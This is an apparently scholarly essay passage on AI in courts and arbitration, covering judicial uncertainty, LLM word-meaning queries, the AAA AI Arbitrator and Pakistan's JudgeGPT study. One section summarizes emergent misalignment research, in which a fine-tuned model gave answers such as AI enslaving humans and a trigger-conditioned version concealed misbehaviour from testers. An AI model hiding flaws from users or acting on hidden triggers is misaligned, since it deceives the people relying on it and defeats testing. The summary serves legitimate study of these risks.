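Since the judge has no reason to prefer either ruling, Cox thinks it would be rational to flip a coin. If it comes up for Turner, an opinion that rules for Turner because necessity is a complete defence has a 50% chance of being right. An opinion that adds "and I flipped a coin" has no chance of being right, because under both theories the case is not a toss-up. A judge who wants to get the case right therefore leaves the coin flip out of the opinion. The published reasons are legally respectable, but they do not explain why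 Turner won rather than Primo.

In *Super-Dicta*, Cox (2025) defends the general claim that a rational, conscientious judge who is uncertain will often decide for reasons that differ from the stated ones. The claim does not depend on coin flips or a 50% split. A judge might break the tie by asking which party could better bear the loss, and saying so would be just as self-defeating. Some judges do admit uncertainty, but Cox thinks they suffer for it. Justice Potter Stewart of the US Supreme Court wrote of obscene material that he knew it when he saw it, and he came to regret the remark.

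One might object that judges have a duty to be candid, and that a theory treating concealment as a grave wrong would make the honest opinion look better. Cox replies that legal theories cannot be adjusted to fit every case, so a judge will sometimes face a choice where no plausible theory supports the confession. That seems right, but she does not show how often this happens. She also doubts that any judge thinks in terms of probabilities and complete theories, so her model simplifies what judges do.

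The argument refutes the claim that human judges can always provide aligned explanations and machines cannot, but it doesn't show that a missing explanation is equally worrying in both cases. If a judge flipped a coin in 100 close deposit disputes, landlords would win about 50. The system that had learned to avoid appeals would give them all 100. Neither would disclose the real reason for its rulings, but only the system would consistently favor one side. Aligned explanations are valuable largely because they would expose this kind of bias. A court that cannot get them from a person or a machine needs another way to detect bias, such as comparing rulings on matched files.

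### Choosing a standard while unsure what is right

Cox's second argument, against people who favour machines, is that promising a better decision helps only if we know what "better" means. Posner is not sure that GPT-5's perfect score on the car accident problem is an improvement over the judges. Law students also apply rules rigidly, and he asked his audience whether they would want law students as judges.

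Even a court with a perfectly obedient system would have to tell it whether to follow the words of the deposit statute or their purpose, and the court may not know which. This problem is separate from misalignment. It is also separate from disagreement, because a judge sitting alone can be just as unsure.

Cox (2023), in *The Uncertain Judge*, argues that picking the most plausible theory and following it is irrational even for a human judge, because it ignores both the chance that the theory is wrong and how serious the consequences would be if it were. This approach, which Cox calls My Favorite Jurisprudence, is also the obvious solution for an AI system.

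Suppose a judge is 51% confident that only rules and precedents matter, and 49% confident that justice matters too. Precedent supports either party equally well, but justice favours the plaintiff. A ruling for the plaintiff is then right on both theories, while a ruling for the defendant is wrong if justice matters too. A judge who consults only the more likely theory may rule for either party, and so may take a 49% risk of error for no benefit.

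Following the most probable theory can even lead a judge to a ruling that is probably wrong. In another of Cox's examples, a judge gives three theories probabilities of 45%, 30% and 25%. The first supports the defendant and the other two support the plaintiff. The approach requires a ruling for the defendant, which the judge believes has a 55% chance of being wrong.

The seriousness of a mistake matters most when the judge is much more confident in one theory than in the other. In Cox's example, the judge is at least 90% confident in a theory that favours the defendant. Ruling for the plaintiff would be a minor mistake if that theory is correct, but ruling for the defendant would be a huge one if the other theory is correct. She does not put numbers on the mistakes, but an invented eviction case shows how such numbers would work.

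A statute lets a landlord evict any tenant whose rent is late, and this tenant's rent was one day late because of a bank error. The court is 90% confident that it should apply the text as written, and 10% confident that it should refuse such a harsh result. Suppose that wrongly letting the tenant stay counts as 1 unit of harm and wrongly evicting her counts as 50. The expected harm is

$$\text{stay: }0.9\times 1=0.9\qquad\qquad \text{evict: }0.1\times 50=5$$

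Eviction is 90% likely to be right, but its expected harm is more than five times as high. If $p$ is the court's confidence in the text, $m$ the harm of wrongly letting her stay and $H$ the harm of wrongly evicting her, letting her stay is the better choice whenever

$$\frac{H}{m}>\frac{p}{1-p}$$

At 90% confidence, a wrongful eviction has to be more than 9 times as bad as the opposite mistake, and at 99%, more than 99 times.

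It is unclear where these units come from. Cox points out that two theories may not share a scale of wrongness, and that one of them may not have degrees of wrongness at all. A strict textualist might deny that letting the tenant stay is a minor mistake, because every exception weakens the rule. The method can also give too much influence to extreme views. If the court were only 1% confident in a theory on which eviction was 1,000 times as bad as the opposite mistake, that theory would still determine the outcome. The calculation therefore shows that a court should not simply follow its favourite theory, but it doesn't provide a reliable alternative, and Cox says that nobody has one.

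### One choice for every case

A court can still act sensibly without solving the general problem. Cox suggests that it should think about how much to decide at once, which she calls the scope of choice. She compares this to choosing between a set menu and individual dishes. Drivers need some rules in advance, such as not swerving for squirrels, because they have no time to think and might end up in a ditch. The rule may work badly for a kangaroo, but kangaroos are rare enough that it could still be worth having.

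Courts have more time, and part of their job is to deal with unusual cases. A new case may also reveal a fact that makes the theory a court favours less plausible. Cox therefore suggests that judging may call for narrower choices, although she does not claim to know the right scope in general. Building a system to follow one theory is a very broad choice, because it settles thousands of eviction cases before anyone has read the files.

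Kieffaber starts from a similar doubt but reaches the opposite conclusion. He thinks nobody can know for certain what is good, so a legal system should settle for certainty about the rules. He also insists that people must be either moralists with a complete account of the good or formalists. Cox's uncertain judge falls between the two, mostly convinced by the text but unwilling to risk a family's home on it. Kieffaber's position does have an advantage, because if courts weigh theories case by case, neither landlord nor tenant can tell from the statute who will win.

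Someone who favours machines could also reply that human judges are no better at handling uncertainty. Cox herself suspects that many lawyers think judges should obviously follow their favourite theory. If most judges do this, they would evict the tenant too, and the machine would only be repeating their mistake. Her case for human judges therefore depends on how often they depart from their usual approach when the stakes are high. She thinks wise judges do, but she has no figures. Even so, judges favour different theories, so a mistaken theory usually affects only some of a court's cases.

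### Whether the point holds for LLMs

Cox explains the problem using a machine that follows programmed rules. LLMs don't work that way, but she argues that the problem extends to systems that learn from data. Writing rules for the machine is like leaving a meal plan for the weekend, where one choice settles many meals. Training a system towards an objective is like choosing a babysitter and saying only "healthy but tasty", which also settles many meals at once.

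An LLM resembles the babysitter, but its training objectives are mostly unrelated to legal theory. Its training data includes opinions by textualists and their critics, and it can argue for either side. Nobody has built a single theory of judging into it, so Cox's criticism does not apply in its simplest form.

A court that uses an LLM still has to tell it how to decide. If the court writes "apply the text", it has picked a theory of interpretation. If it doesn't specify one, training may already have inclined the model toward a theory that nobody chose. GPT-4o behaved like a formalist in Posner and Saran's experiment, and their prompts did not change that.

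A model that sometimes followed one theory and sometimes another would not solve the problem either. Suppose it followed the text in 90% of runs on the eviction file and let the tenant stay in the other 10%. The expected harm would be

$$0.9\times 5+0.1\times 0.9=4.59$$

This is almost as bad as always evicting, and tenants in identical situations would get different results. Taking uncertainty seriously means weighing how much harm each mistake would do, which a model does not do just by varying its answers.

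Developers could instead train a model to imitate judges who handle uncertainty well. Cox accepts that this might work to some extent, but doubts the result would be principled and sees a significant risk of distortion. In *Primo v. Turner*, for example, the judge's opinion presents the law on necessity as clear and leaves out the coin, so a model trained on it would learn that an agonising case was easy.

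A more promising approach is to build systems that detect when they are uncertain about what people want. Cox takes this idea from a 2021 textbook by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which describes machines that act cautiously and ask questions when they are unsure of their objective. She thinks such machines might be suitable even for courts, provided that they work in conversation with people. In the eviction case, the system could report that the text and the equities conflict, that someone could wrongly lose her home, and that a judge should decide. It would not do so if it had learned to treat the question as settled, because it would not detect the conflict.

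For LLMs, Cox's argument is mainly about which cases a court lets them decide alone. Uncertainty about which theory is right is no reason to prefer a human when every plausible theory gives the same answer, as with the tenant who left the flat spotless. But when theories conflict and a mistake would be serious, a court has reason to leave the decision to a judge, even if an LLM does as well as judges on average.

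### Objections to a perfectly aligned judge

Some people would object to an AI judge even if it aimed at exactly the right thing, explained itself truthfully and handled uncertainty wisely.

One objection is that even if an AI decided a close case just as fairly, the losing side could not hold it responsible as it could a person. Posner said in his lecture that if a close case could go either way, he wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". He also noted that judges belong to institutions that respond to political and social pressure, which would be hard to reproduce artificially.

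The American legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson emphasise role reversal, the idea that people should be judged by someone who could be judged in turn. A judge who evicts a tenant may also rent and could face eviction, but an AI system could not.

Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi objects in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that predicting a good judge's decisions is not deciding on legal reasons. This objection would also stand even if the predictions never failed and the system always reached the lawful result. If the predictions failed in a new kind of case, that would be an alignment problem as well.

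Better specification or testing would not answer these objections, so they are not alignment concerns. Even a biased human judge would satisfy the first two, because the parties can hold a human judge responsible and the judge could one day be a defendant. All of these objections may be good reasons to keep AI from deciding cases, but people can accept them without believing that AI has the wrong aims.

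These objections are also weaker when both sides freely choose an AI system, as two companies might to settle a dispute over a late delivery. The American Arbitration Association has developed an AI platform for settling disputes, and Posner thinks AI judging may catch on in private arbitration before it does in courts.

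## The argument that general alignment worries should not block narrow tools

A court does not need to solve the alignment problem before it buys software that sorts exhibits by date. Someone can accept the whole case against AI judges and still think it has no bearing on a tool this modest. In full, the argument is:

1. The gravest alignment worries concern capable systems that have broad goals and the freedom to act on them.
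2. A tool that performs one bounded, checkable task has neither.
3. Keeping such tools out has costs, because cases take longer and some people never get a hearing.
4. Courts should therefore judge each tool on its own record, not on worries about AI in general.

The argument's defenders tend to rely on parts of it. Coan and Surden, in *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation*, come closest to endorsing its conclusion. They argue that sensibly weighing the benefits and drawbacks of LLMs requires considering how a court will use them. They see more promise in using LLMs for research and editing, and in busy lower courts, than in hard constitutional cases. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit body that administers private disputes, relies on the second and third premises when it promotes its "AI Arbitrator". An AAA official quoted in Akin's *International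 Arbitration* describes the AI as assisting with "defined workflow tasks". The association's president, Bridget McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, argues that growing caseloads and legal costs require new technology, according to National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026).

The first premise fits the evidence from current models fairly well, since most of the alarming incidents involved agents using software tools. But it covers only the most serious worries, because a model can misreport what it has read even when it has no freedom to act.

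### What it costs to keep a tool out

Some courts have very large backlogs. Brazil's National Council of Justice counted about 84 million pending cases at the end of 2023, and Curl and colleagues report that the country's courts have deployed various AI tools in response. They also describe a Brazilian decision, drafted with ChatGPT, that cited precedents that did not exist.

A small time saving can matter a great deal to a court with a growing backlog. Suppose a court receives 10,000 deposit claims a year and its judges decide 9,500, so the backlog grows by 500 every year. A tool that prepares chronologies cuts the time a judge spends on each case by 10%. The same judges can now decide about 10,560 cases a year, and the backlog shrinks. If checking the chronologies uses up half the time saved, they can decide 10,000, and the backlog stops growing. If checking uses up all of it, the court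 gains nothing. The benefit therefore depends on the chronologies being much quicker to check than to prepare. It also depends on the bottleneck being judges' reading time rather than, for example, a shortage of courtrooms.

The American Arbitration Association's (AAA) own figures are hard to interpret. Its product web page, *AI Arbitrator*, advertises savings of 20–25% in time and 35–45% in cost. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that the association has also said a case will take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, which would be a saving of 40–50%. Neither set of figures began as a record of decided cases. The AAA's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* was already attributing the lower time saving to "early testing" in October 2025, and the tool had still not produced an award by March 2026, according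 to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026).

Access to justice also depends on price. A claimant pays $2,500 to use the AI Arbitrator. That may be reasonable for a subcontractor owed $40,000, but it is no help to a tenant trying to recover a €900 deposit. A Canadian competitor, ADR Chambers (2026), says it built its AI platform for small disputes, with a fixed fee and a result in under two months.

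Still, the third premise is correct that excluding AI has drawbacks. As Coan and Surden point out, LLMs should be compared with people, and the realistic alternative to an AI chronology may be a judge who skims the file in twenty minutes. How much risk a court should accept to avoid that depends on whether the tool is as limited as described in the second premise.

### A narrow model, a narrow task and narrow authority

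People call a tool "narrow" for at least three reasons. A narrow model can do only one kind of thing. Estonia's payment-order system, for instance, could not write a poem or flatter a judge. A narrow task is a limited request, such as "list the events in this file by date", given to a system that may be able to handle many others. Narrow authority means that the output has little direct effect, because someone else must still decide.

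A tool can be narrow in one of these ways without the others. Estonia's system is a narrow model with a narrow task, but it has considerable authority because its order binds a debtor who does not object. The AAA sells a Resolution Simulator, announced in March (American Arbitration Association, 2026), that uses the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator to tell one party how an arbitrator might resolve a dispute. Its task is as broad as deciding the whole case, but the result binds nobody. It still has some authority, since a contractor might abandon a good claim because the simulated decision went badly.

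Most of the AI tools that courts now use are general models behind a restricted interface, and the AI Arbitrator appears to be one too. Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator* calls it a narrow product, trained on AAA awards, that uses "structured prompts and conversational AI". The AAA reports training it on more than 1,500 construction awards, which is far too little text to teach a system to read English. Its general ability to read contracts and write reasons almost certainly came from a model already trained on a great deal of other text.

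Each kind of narrowness protects against different failures. A tester can hope to cover most of what a narrow model will ever do. Restricting a general model to one task limits what people ask it, but its answers still draw on everything it learned in training, including any tendency to agree with its user or favour its developer. Narrow authority limits the damage from a bad answer, so long as the person who decides has some other basis for the decision, but it does not improve the answer itself.

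The second premise is therefore true of narrow models, but few courts are buying those. For other models, whether the premise holds depends on whether the task can actually be checked and the model's authority is actually narrow.

### Emergent misalignment

A developer can train a general model further on examples of one task, a step known as fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) reports an experiment that gives a reason to doubt that fine-tuning makes a model narrower, or even that it leaves the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged.

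Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws and did not mention them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment because the fine-tuning data contained nothing about enslaving humans.

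Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the flawed code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The effect therefore seems to have depended on examples of an assistant slipping flaws into code for a user who had not asked for them. In another version of the experiment, the model misbehaved only when a prompt contained a particular trigger, so a tester who didn't know the trigger could have found nothing wrong.

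Later work found that the effect is not limited to code. Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports (*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in very small models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by OpenAI researchers, reports that the effect can be traced to patterns inside the model that correspond to something like a malicious character, and that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore the model's behaviour.

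Legal fine-tuning could presumably go wrong in the same way if the examples showed a lawyer quietly misleading clients. Honest awards are closer to the secure code. In *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, published in Mealey's International Arbitration Report, the lawyer Omer Er worries that the AAA's 1,500 awards contain the biases of past arbitrators. That concern is fair, but a model that copied those biases would not be showing emergent misalignment. The vendor that rewards drafts for being accepted with few changes is a more worrying case. If its training teaches a model to hide the weak point in an argument from the judge, the training resembles the flawed code in the way that seems to have mattered.

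A restricted interface offers some protection. Users of a chronology tool won't ask it questions like what it would do as ruler of the world, and a judge would notice an answer of that kind in a chronology. The experiments cast more doubt on the claim that a vendor can establish a tool's safety by testing it on the task it was trained for, since the changes in Betley's model appeared outside that task. A court that extends a fine-tuned tool from chronologies to draft orders should test it again as if it were new.

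### Checking a chronology

The narrow-tool argument is strongest for chronologies. Suppose the file in a deposit dispute contains 200 documents, and a tool selects 40 as relevant and lists the date and a description of the event in each. The judge can check all 40 entries against the documents in about an hour, and would discover any letter the tool had invented.

Suppose a tool that lists the relevant documents in a tenancy case leaves out the tenant's letter about a leak, which explains the stain on the carpet. The letter is then among the 160 documents not on the list. A judge who opens 16 of them at random has a 10% chance of finding it, and to be certain of finding it would have to read all 160, which is the work the tool was supposed to save. Wrong emphasis is also hard to detect with spot checks. "Tenant complains about flat" and "tenant reports leak" could both describe the letter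 accurately, but only the second gives the judge a reason to read it.

The parties are much better placed to catch an omission. The tenant wrote the letter, so she knows about it and has good reason to object if it is missing. The AAA uses this check by letting both sides comment on its AI's timeline and summaries of the claims before the arbitrator relies on them. The check requires almost nothing from the court, and it works against a misaligned tool as well as one that makes mistakes, because it does not depend on what the tool reports about its own work. It works less well for a tenant who has no lawyer and does not realise that the leak matters legally.

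If both sides can see and correct the chronology, the second premise is close to true. The tool may be a general model with unknown tendencies, but the people with the most to lose from its errors can check its output.

### Asking an LLM what a word means

Judge Newsom's question about whether "landscaping" covers an in-ground trampoline looks even narrower. It arose in an insurance dispute, *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024). Newsom agreed with the result but wrote a separate concurrence, proposing that judges who look for the ordinary meaning of legal texts consider consulting LLMs alongside dictionaries and other tools. In *United States v. Deleon* later that year, he compared several models' answers on whether a robber who threatens people with a gun has "physically restrained" them, a finding that can lengthen the sentence.

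According to *Against AI Jurisprudence* (Pruss and Allen, 2025), Newsom favors LLMs because they learn from everyday language, take account of context and are easy to use. He also thinks they are probably harder to manipulate than dictionaries, provided the judge documents the research. With a dictionary, a judge can look for a convenient definition. Pruss and Allen give the example of a Florida judge who struck down a mask mandate on public transport in 2022 after choosing a definition of "sanitation" that covered cleaning things but not keeping them clean.

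Although the question is bounded, a judge has no document in the file against which to check the answer. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, argue that LLMs face two gaps. The reliability gap is that small changes to a prompt can reverse the answer. They re-examined their opponents' examples and found the results brittle and often arbitrary. The epistemic gap is that a perfectly stable answer may still not measure what words mean to the people who use them. They compare this to surveying an enormous number of cereal buyers about the temperature of the sun, which would produce a precise figure for the wrong thing.

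A judge can partly address the reliability gap by asking the question many times, in different words, and reporting how often the answer changes. Coan and Surden showed why this is necessary in a small simulation, where they put the questions from two Supreme Court cases, on abortion and affirmative action, to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The two models gave largely the same answers, but they were highly sensitive to how the question was framed and reversed their answers whenever they were given a standard counterargument. Those models are old, and newer ones may be more consistent. Repetition cannot close the epistemic gap, though, because a model could give the same wrong answer to every wording.

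Curl and colleagues give a reason to expect such errors. A model's initial training text might reflect ordinary usage, but the later training that makes it helpful and polite uses examples from a small, unrepresentative group of people and increasingly from other models. Some users noticed that ChatGPT used the word "delve" unusually often, which Curl and colleagues attribute to training data from workers in Nigeria and Kenya, where the word is more common in formal English. That change was unintended and harmless, but the same process could change how a model interprets "landscaping" without anyone noticing.

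Curl and colleagues also reject the comparison between an LLM and a law clerk. Judges choose and employ their clerks, and would object if a clerk took instructions from OpenAI. Newsom's point about manipulation concerns the judge rather than the developer. If a judge publishes every prompt and answer, readers can see whether the judge shopped for a result, but not whether the developer slanted the model. Newsom may be right that LLMs constrain judges better than dictionaries do, but Curl and colleagues are right that LLMs give companies a new kind of influence.

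Pruss and Allen's objection would remain even if the model were perfectly accurate. They accept for the sake of argument that an LLM could report what ordinary people think a word means, and there is some evidence that it can. In one line of research, models' judgments about what counts as a vehicle correlated with those of 2,800 English speakers. But suppose a sign bans vehicles from a park and 60% of people would call a baby stroller a vehicle. Someone must still decide whether a rule made to protect people on foot should keep strollers out. Pruss and Allen argue that this is a choice about values, and that a poll, real or simulated, has no democratic authority to make it. Coan and Surden similarly propose a "law of conservation of judgment", under which a judge who removes a value judgment from one stage of a decision moves it to another, such as the wording of the prompt.

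Only part of this dispute is about alignment. The worry about developers' influence is an alignment concern. But Grimmelman and colleagues could still consider a perfectly aligned model the wrong instrument, and Pruss and Allen would object to it however well it worked. Judging the tool "on its own record" doesn't help much, because that requires agreement on the right answers.

Newsom's use of the tool did little harm in *Snell* because its authority was narrow. The University of Chicago Law School notes that the meaning of "landscaping" ultimately did not determine the outcome. If the parties had agreed about everything except that word, the tool's answer to the same query would determine who paid. Judges also disagreed about ChatGPT in *Ross v. United States*, where the majority of a Washington, D.C. appeals court rejected it as a guide to common knowledge, while a dissenting judge used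 its answers to support his position.

A judge could avoid much of the difficulty by instead asking an LLM to find contractors' advertisements, trade manuals and earlier cases that use the word "landscaping", and then reading those sources. Curl and colleagues accept this kind of use. The model might still return a slanted sample, but each side's lawyers can add what it missed, and the judge draws the conclusion.

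### The AI arbitrator

The AAA's product is the hardest test of the argument, because its makers call it narrow and it drafts entire decisions. AAA-ICDR (2025), the association and its international division, launched it in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes in which both sides agreed to a decision based only on documents. Excluding cases with live witnesses avoids at least the part of assessing credibility that requires watching someone testify.

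The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) require both sides to agree to AI-led arbitration. If the respondent refuses, a case that already belongs with the association goes to its ordinary process. The parties file written arguments and evidence, then comment on the AI's summaries. The AI selects a human arbitrator from the association's list and drafts an award, which may include damages and legal fees, with brief reasons. The human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft, and signs the final award. The final award is normally due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

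The documents here differ on whether the AI decides anything. The product page says that only the human arbitrator decides, but under the rules the parties consent to have the AI "make a preliminary decision", which the human then reviews. ADR Chambers says more bluntly of its similar system that the AI makes findings of fact and law and reaches a decision, and a human confirms that the reasoning is sound. Both systems work in much the same order, so a party learns very little from the difference in wording. How often the human departs from the draft matters more, and Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026) warns that a first draft tends to set the substance of the final one.

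The task is narrow only in the type of dispute it covers. Unlike a chronology, it involves nearly every step of a judge's work, from finding facts to choosing a remedy. Review by the parties worked well for the chronology, but here they never see the AI's analysis of the key issues or its draft award, where review matters most. A contractor can correct a summary that omits an invoice, but cannot point out that the draft misread the clause on late payment. Showing both sides the draft and giving them a week to respond would fix this, though it would slow the process.

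Critics have also objected to how the arbitrator is chosen, since the AI uses criteria that the association has not published. The rules partly address this by having the association replace an arbitrator if a party objects on grounds such as bias, but the AI also chooses the replacement.

Consent is a stronger safeguard. Two construction companies that choose this process know roughly what they are getting, and they can agree to make the award advisory. But if they accept a binding award, it is harder to challenge than a trial court's decision. The arbitrator can later correct only clerical and arithmetical errors. David Horton, a law professor, told Bloomberg Government that American courts can overturn an award only on limited grounds, such as misconduct or bias, and generally cannot examine the arbitrator's reasoning. He doubts that an invented citation would be enough by itself to overturn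 one. In a case against the games company Valve, the losing party tried to overturn an award by alleging that an AAA arbitrator had used ChatGPT to decide the dispute. The case did not involve the AI Arbitrator, and a federal court dismissed it in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on the allegation.

The fourth premise requires a record, but the association's published figures cover savings in time and money, not whether the awards were right. A useful record would show how often arbitrators changed the outcome in the draft, and how often they would have reached a different outcome without seeing the draft. Such a record is harder to build with so few cases. Quinn Emanuel attributes the absence of awards by March 2026 partly to the requirement that both sides consent. That requirement makes the experiment acceptable, but it also slows the collection of evidence about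 it.

The tool has meanwhile become less narrow, and now handles commercial disputes as well as construction. AAA-ICDR's *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), a February presentation, describes it as designed to expand into other domains. According to Bloomberg Government, the association expects it to reach consumer and employment law eventually. By the logic of the fourth premise, each extension needs a new track record, because accuracy on unpaid invoices is weak evidence of accuracy on unfair dismissal. Consent would also mean less in employment cases, because an employee, like a tenant with a standard lease, may have had no real choice.

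### How far a ban on AI decisions reaches

Arbitration bodies have mostly tried to allow AI tools while keeping the decision with the arbitrators. *ICC AI Protocol Seeks To Preserve Arbitrators' Authority* (Bolado, 2026) reports that the International Chamber of Commerce is preparing a framework of this kind. The Stockholm Chamber of Commerce's guide goes a little further. According to Mondaq, it bars tribunals from delegating the decision, or the reasoning that leads to it, to "anyone or anything".

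Even this stricter rule leaves room for AI in legal reasoning. If an arbitrator asks an LLM for the best argument against her provisional view, reads the cases it cites and works out why the argument fails, she has done her own reasoning. The risk that an AI judge would be misaligned is no reason to forbid this, so the narrow-tool argument succeeds to that extent.

The argument for allowing narrow tools fails when it relies on the assumption that answering a small question gives a tool little power. Suppose a landlord and tenant agree that the tenant spilled wine on the carpet, that cleaning it cost €300 and that the lease excuses "ordinary wear". They disagree only about whether ordinary wear includes a wine stain. A judge who asks an LLM that question and adopts its answer has let the LLM decide the case, even though the question was only about the meaning of two words.

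## When a judge's reliance on AI turns into delegation

A judge who asks an LLM whether ordinary wear includes a wine stain might use the answer as a prompt to look up how other courts have treated stains, or she might copy it straight into her ruling. The ruling could look the same either way. The argument for narrow tools assumes that judges check what a tool gives them, so it depends on how judges behave as well as how the tool is built.

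A judge relies on a tool when she lets its output affect a decision without working out the same point herself. Judges have long relied on clerks, dictionaries and pocket calculators. Reliance is justified if the judge has good grounds to think the output is at least as likely to be right as her own work, or if she has checked it closely enough that she would probably have noticed a mistake. She over-relies if she gives the output more weight than the tool's track record and her own checks support. Reliance becomes delegation in effect when the output settles a question that she is charged with settling, even if she signs the order.

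Over-reliance and delegation often occur together, but either can occur alone. A judge who accepts a wrong date from a chronology has relied on it too much, but she has delegated nothing important if the date doesn't affect the result. If a judge lets a very accurate tool pick the winner of every deposit dispute, she may rarely issue a wrong order, but she has still delegated those decisions.

Akdemir, Lim and colleagues, in *AI-Judicial Simulation*, discuss "simulated judgments", in which an LLM helps to produce the opinion while the judge keeps "ultimate epistemic control". That control is hard to observe from outside. One test would give judges the same closed case file with a draft opinion attached. Half the drafts would rule for the tenant and half for the landlord. If nearly every judge signs whichever draft she receives, the drafts are determining the outcome. If the two groups' rulings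 differ less, the result is harder to interpret, because a good argument in a draft can also change a careful judge's mind.

Judges can also rely on a tool too little. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman cite research by Victoria Angelova and others in which only about 10% of judges outperformed a tool that predicts reoffending. The other judges would presumably have done no worse by following the tool, but a judge may not know which group she belongs to. The finding also concerns predictions that later events can prove right or wrong, unlike a ruling on ordinary wear.

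### How checking gives way

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without the scrutiny one would give the question unaided. Accurate tools make it more likely, because checking their work rarely turns up an error. If 4 drafts in 100 are wrong, a judge who thoroughly checks her first 20 has a 44% chance of finding no errors ($0.96^{20}$). If 1 in 100 is wrong, the chance is 82%. She could reasonably conclude that checking isn't worth her time, and the next wrong draft would then get through.

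Anchoring can affect even a judge who reads every AI draft. People who see a number or an answer tend to stay close to it, even when they know it may be wrong. Suppose a judge working alone would have let the landlord keep €300 of a €900 deposit. The draft lets the landlord keep €600, which seems high to her, so she reduces it to €500. Her edit looks like independent review, but the draft has cost the tenant €200. A court that measures judges' independence by how often they change drafts would therefore overestimate it.

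The evidence about judges on this point is more limited than one might expect. Nielsen and colleagues cite *Judges in the Lab*, the seven-country experiment, as finding that an arbitrary number affected sentences at least as much as precedent did. But precedent had a barely detectable effect in that study, so the comparison doesn't show that the number had a large effect.

Reading the summary more carefully doesn't reveal omissions, such as the tenant's missing letter about the leak. A colleague who read the same summary wouldn't notice them either.

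Using an LLM to draft reasons after the judge has decided weakens the test that writing them normally provides, although it seems safer because the tool has no part in choosing the result. An LLM can produce a fluent argument for either side, so the judge may never encounter the difficulty that would have changed her mind. Nielsen and colleagues describe John Zhuang Liu and Xueyao Li's study of a Chinese court, where judges reached a decision and then prompted an LLM to justify it. The model's arguments always supported the judge's initial view, and Liu and Li warn that judges can easily overlook errors that agree with what they already think. A judge would preserve some of the test by writing a few sentences of reasons herself before opening the tool.

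Over time, judges may also get out of practice. Nielsen and colleagues cite research in which some ways of working with AI impaired what people usually learn from doing a task. Nobody seems to have followed judges for long enough to know whether this happens to them. If it does, a judge who has read AI chronologies for five years may be worse at noticing when one leaves out a letter that must be in the file, and a clerk who started with the tool may never have learned to notice.

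### The JudgeGPT experiment in Pakistan

The best evidence on how judges use such a tool in real work comes from Pakistan, which has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with the country's Federal Judicial Academy to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. Like commercial legal research tools, it first searches a database, here about 129,000 judgments and statutes, and links its answers to the sources. Judges cannot tell from these links whether the search missed a binding decision.

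The researchers randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges, about half of all those in the country, to three groups.

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Training | Use per judge by week 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use the tool in judicial work | Nearly 60 logins, over 200 prompts |
| Generic training | 180 | Yes | Law and technology in general | About 20 logins, under 50 prompts |
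| Control | 182 | No | Law and technology in general | None |

Both courses had six lectures. The targeted course taught judges to use the tool for research, summaries and drafting, and repeatedly warned them to check its answers against the sources. It also included homework that required AI, which accounts for some of the extra use.

In a survey about three months after the course, judges who had the tool and targeted training were 13 percentage points more likely than the control group to report using generative AI frequently. But 55% of the control group also reported frequent use, so the experiment compares JudgeGPT with chatbots the judges found themselves, rather than with work done without AI. Support for using AI in judging rose by about 0.2 points on a four-point scale in both groups that had the tool.

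The most striking result is an estimated increase in the number of cases courts resolved, which comes from comparing districts rather than the three groups. Pakistan publishes these figures by district and year, and the latest ones covered 2024, before the control group had begun its course. Mehmood and colleagues therefore compared districts by the share of their judges in a first wave of 487, trained in March 2024. In the median district, where the share was about 20%, they estimate that the programme led to 1,848 more resolved cases a year, an increase of 6.3% over the average. Judges did not report working longer hours.

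The size of this effect is open to doubt. Judges volunteered for the programme, so the share of treated judges in a district depended partly on how many had signed up, although the researchers found that districts with high and low shares had been similar beforehand. In their summary statistics, the share also averages 1.68 and reaches 48, when a share cannot exceed 1. A few districts with faulty values could distort the estimate, though it stays positive when the researchers leave out any one region.

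If 20% of the judges produced a 6.3% increase for the whole district, the estimate also implies that each of them resolved about 32% more cases. Yet judges in the study decided about 120 cases a month on average, and those who used JudgeGPT in a given month of 2024 had between 10 and 24 conversations with it. Even if every conversation concerned a different case, they used the tool in at most a fifth of their cases. It may have helped with the most time-consuming ones, or taught judges things they could reuse, but a 32% gain still seems too large. The researchers' estimate that JudgeGPT saves $38.50 for every dollar spent also depends on the 6.3% figure.

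Faster decisions could also be worse. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell very slightly in districts with more trained judges, though this result was no longer statistically significant after the strictest corrections. It will take several years to see whether higher courts reverse more of the decisions. The researchers also had GPT-5-mini compare opinions by the same judge from before and after the programme. It rated the later opinion better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with the tool and targeted training, and in 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers who checked a sample agreed with GPT-5-mini 71% of the time and with each other 73% of the time.

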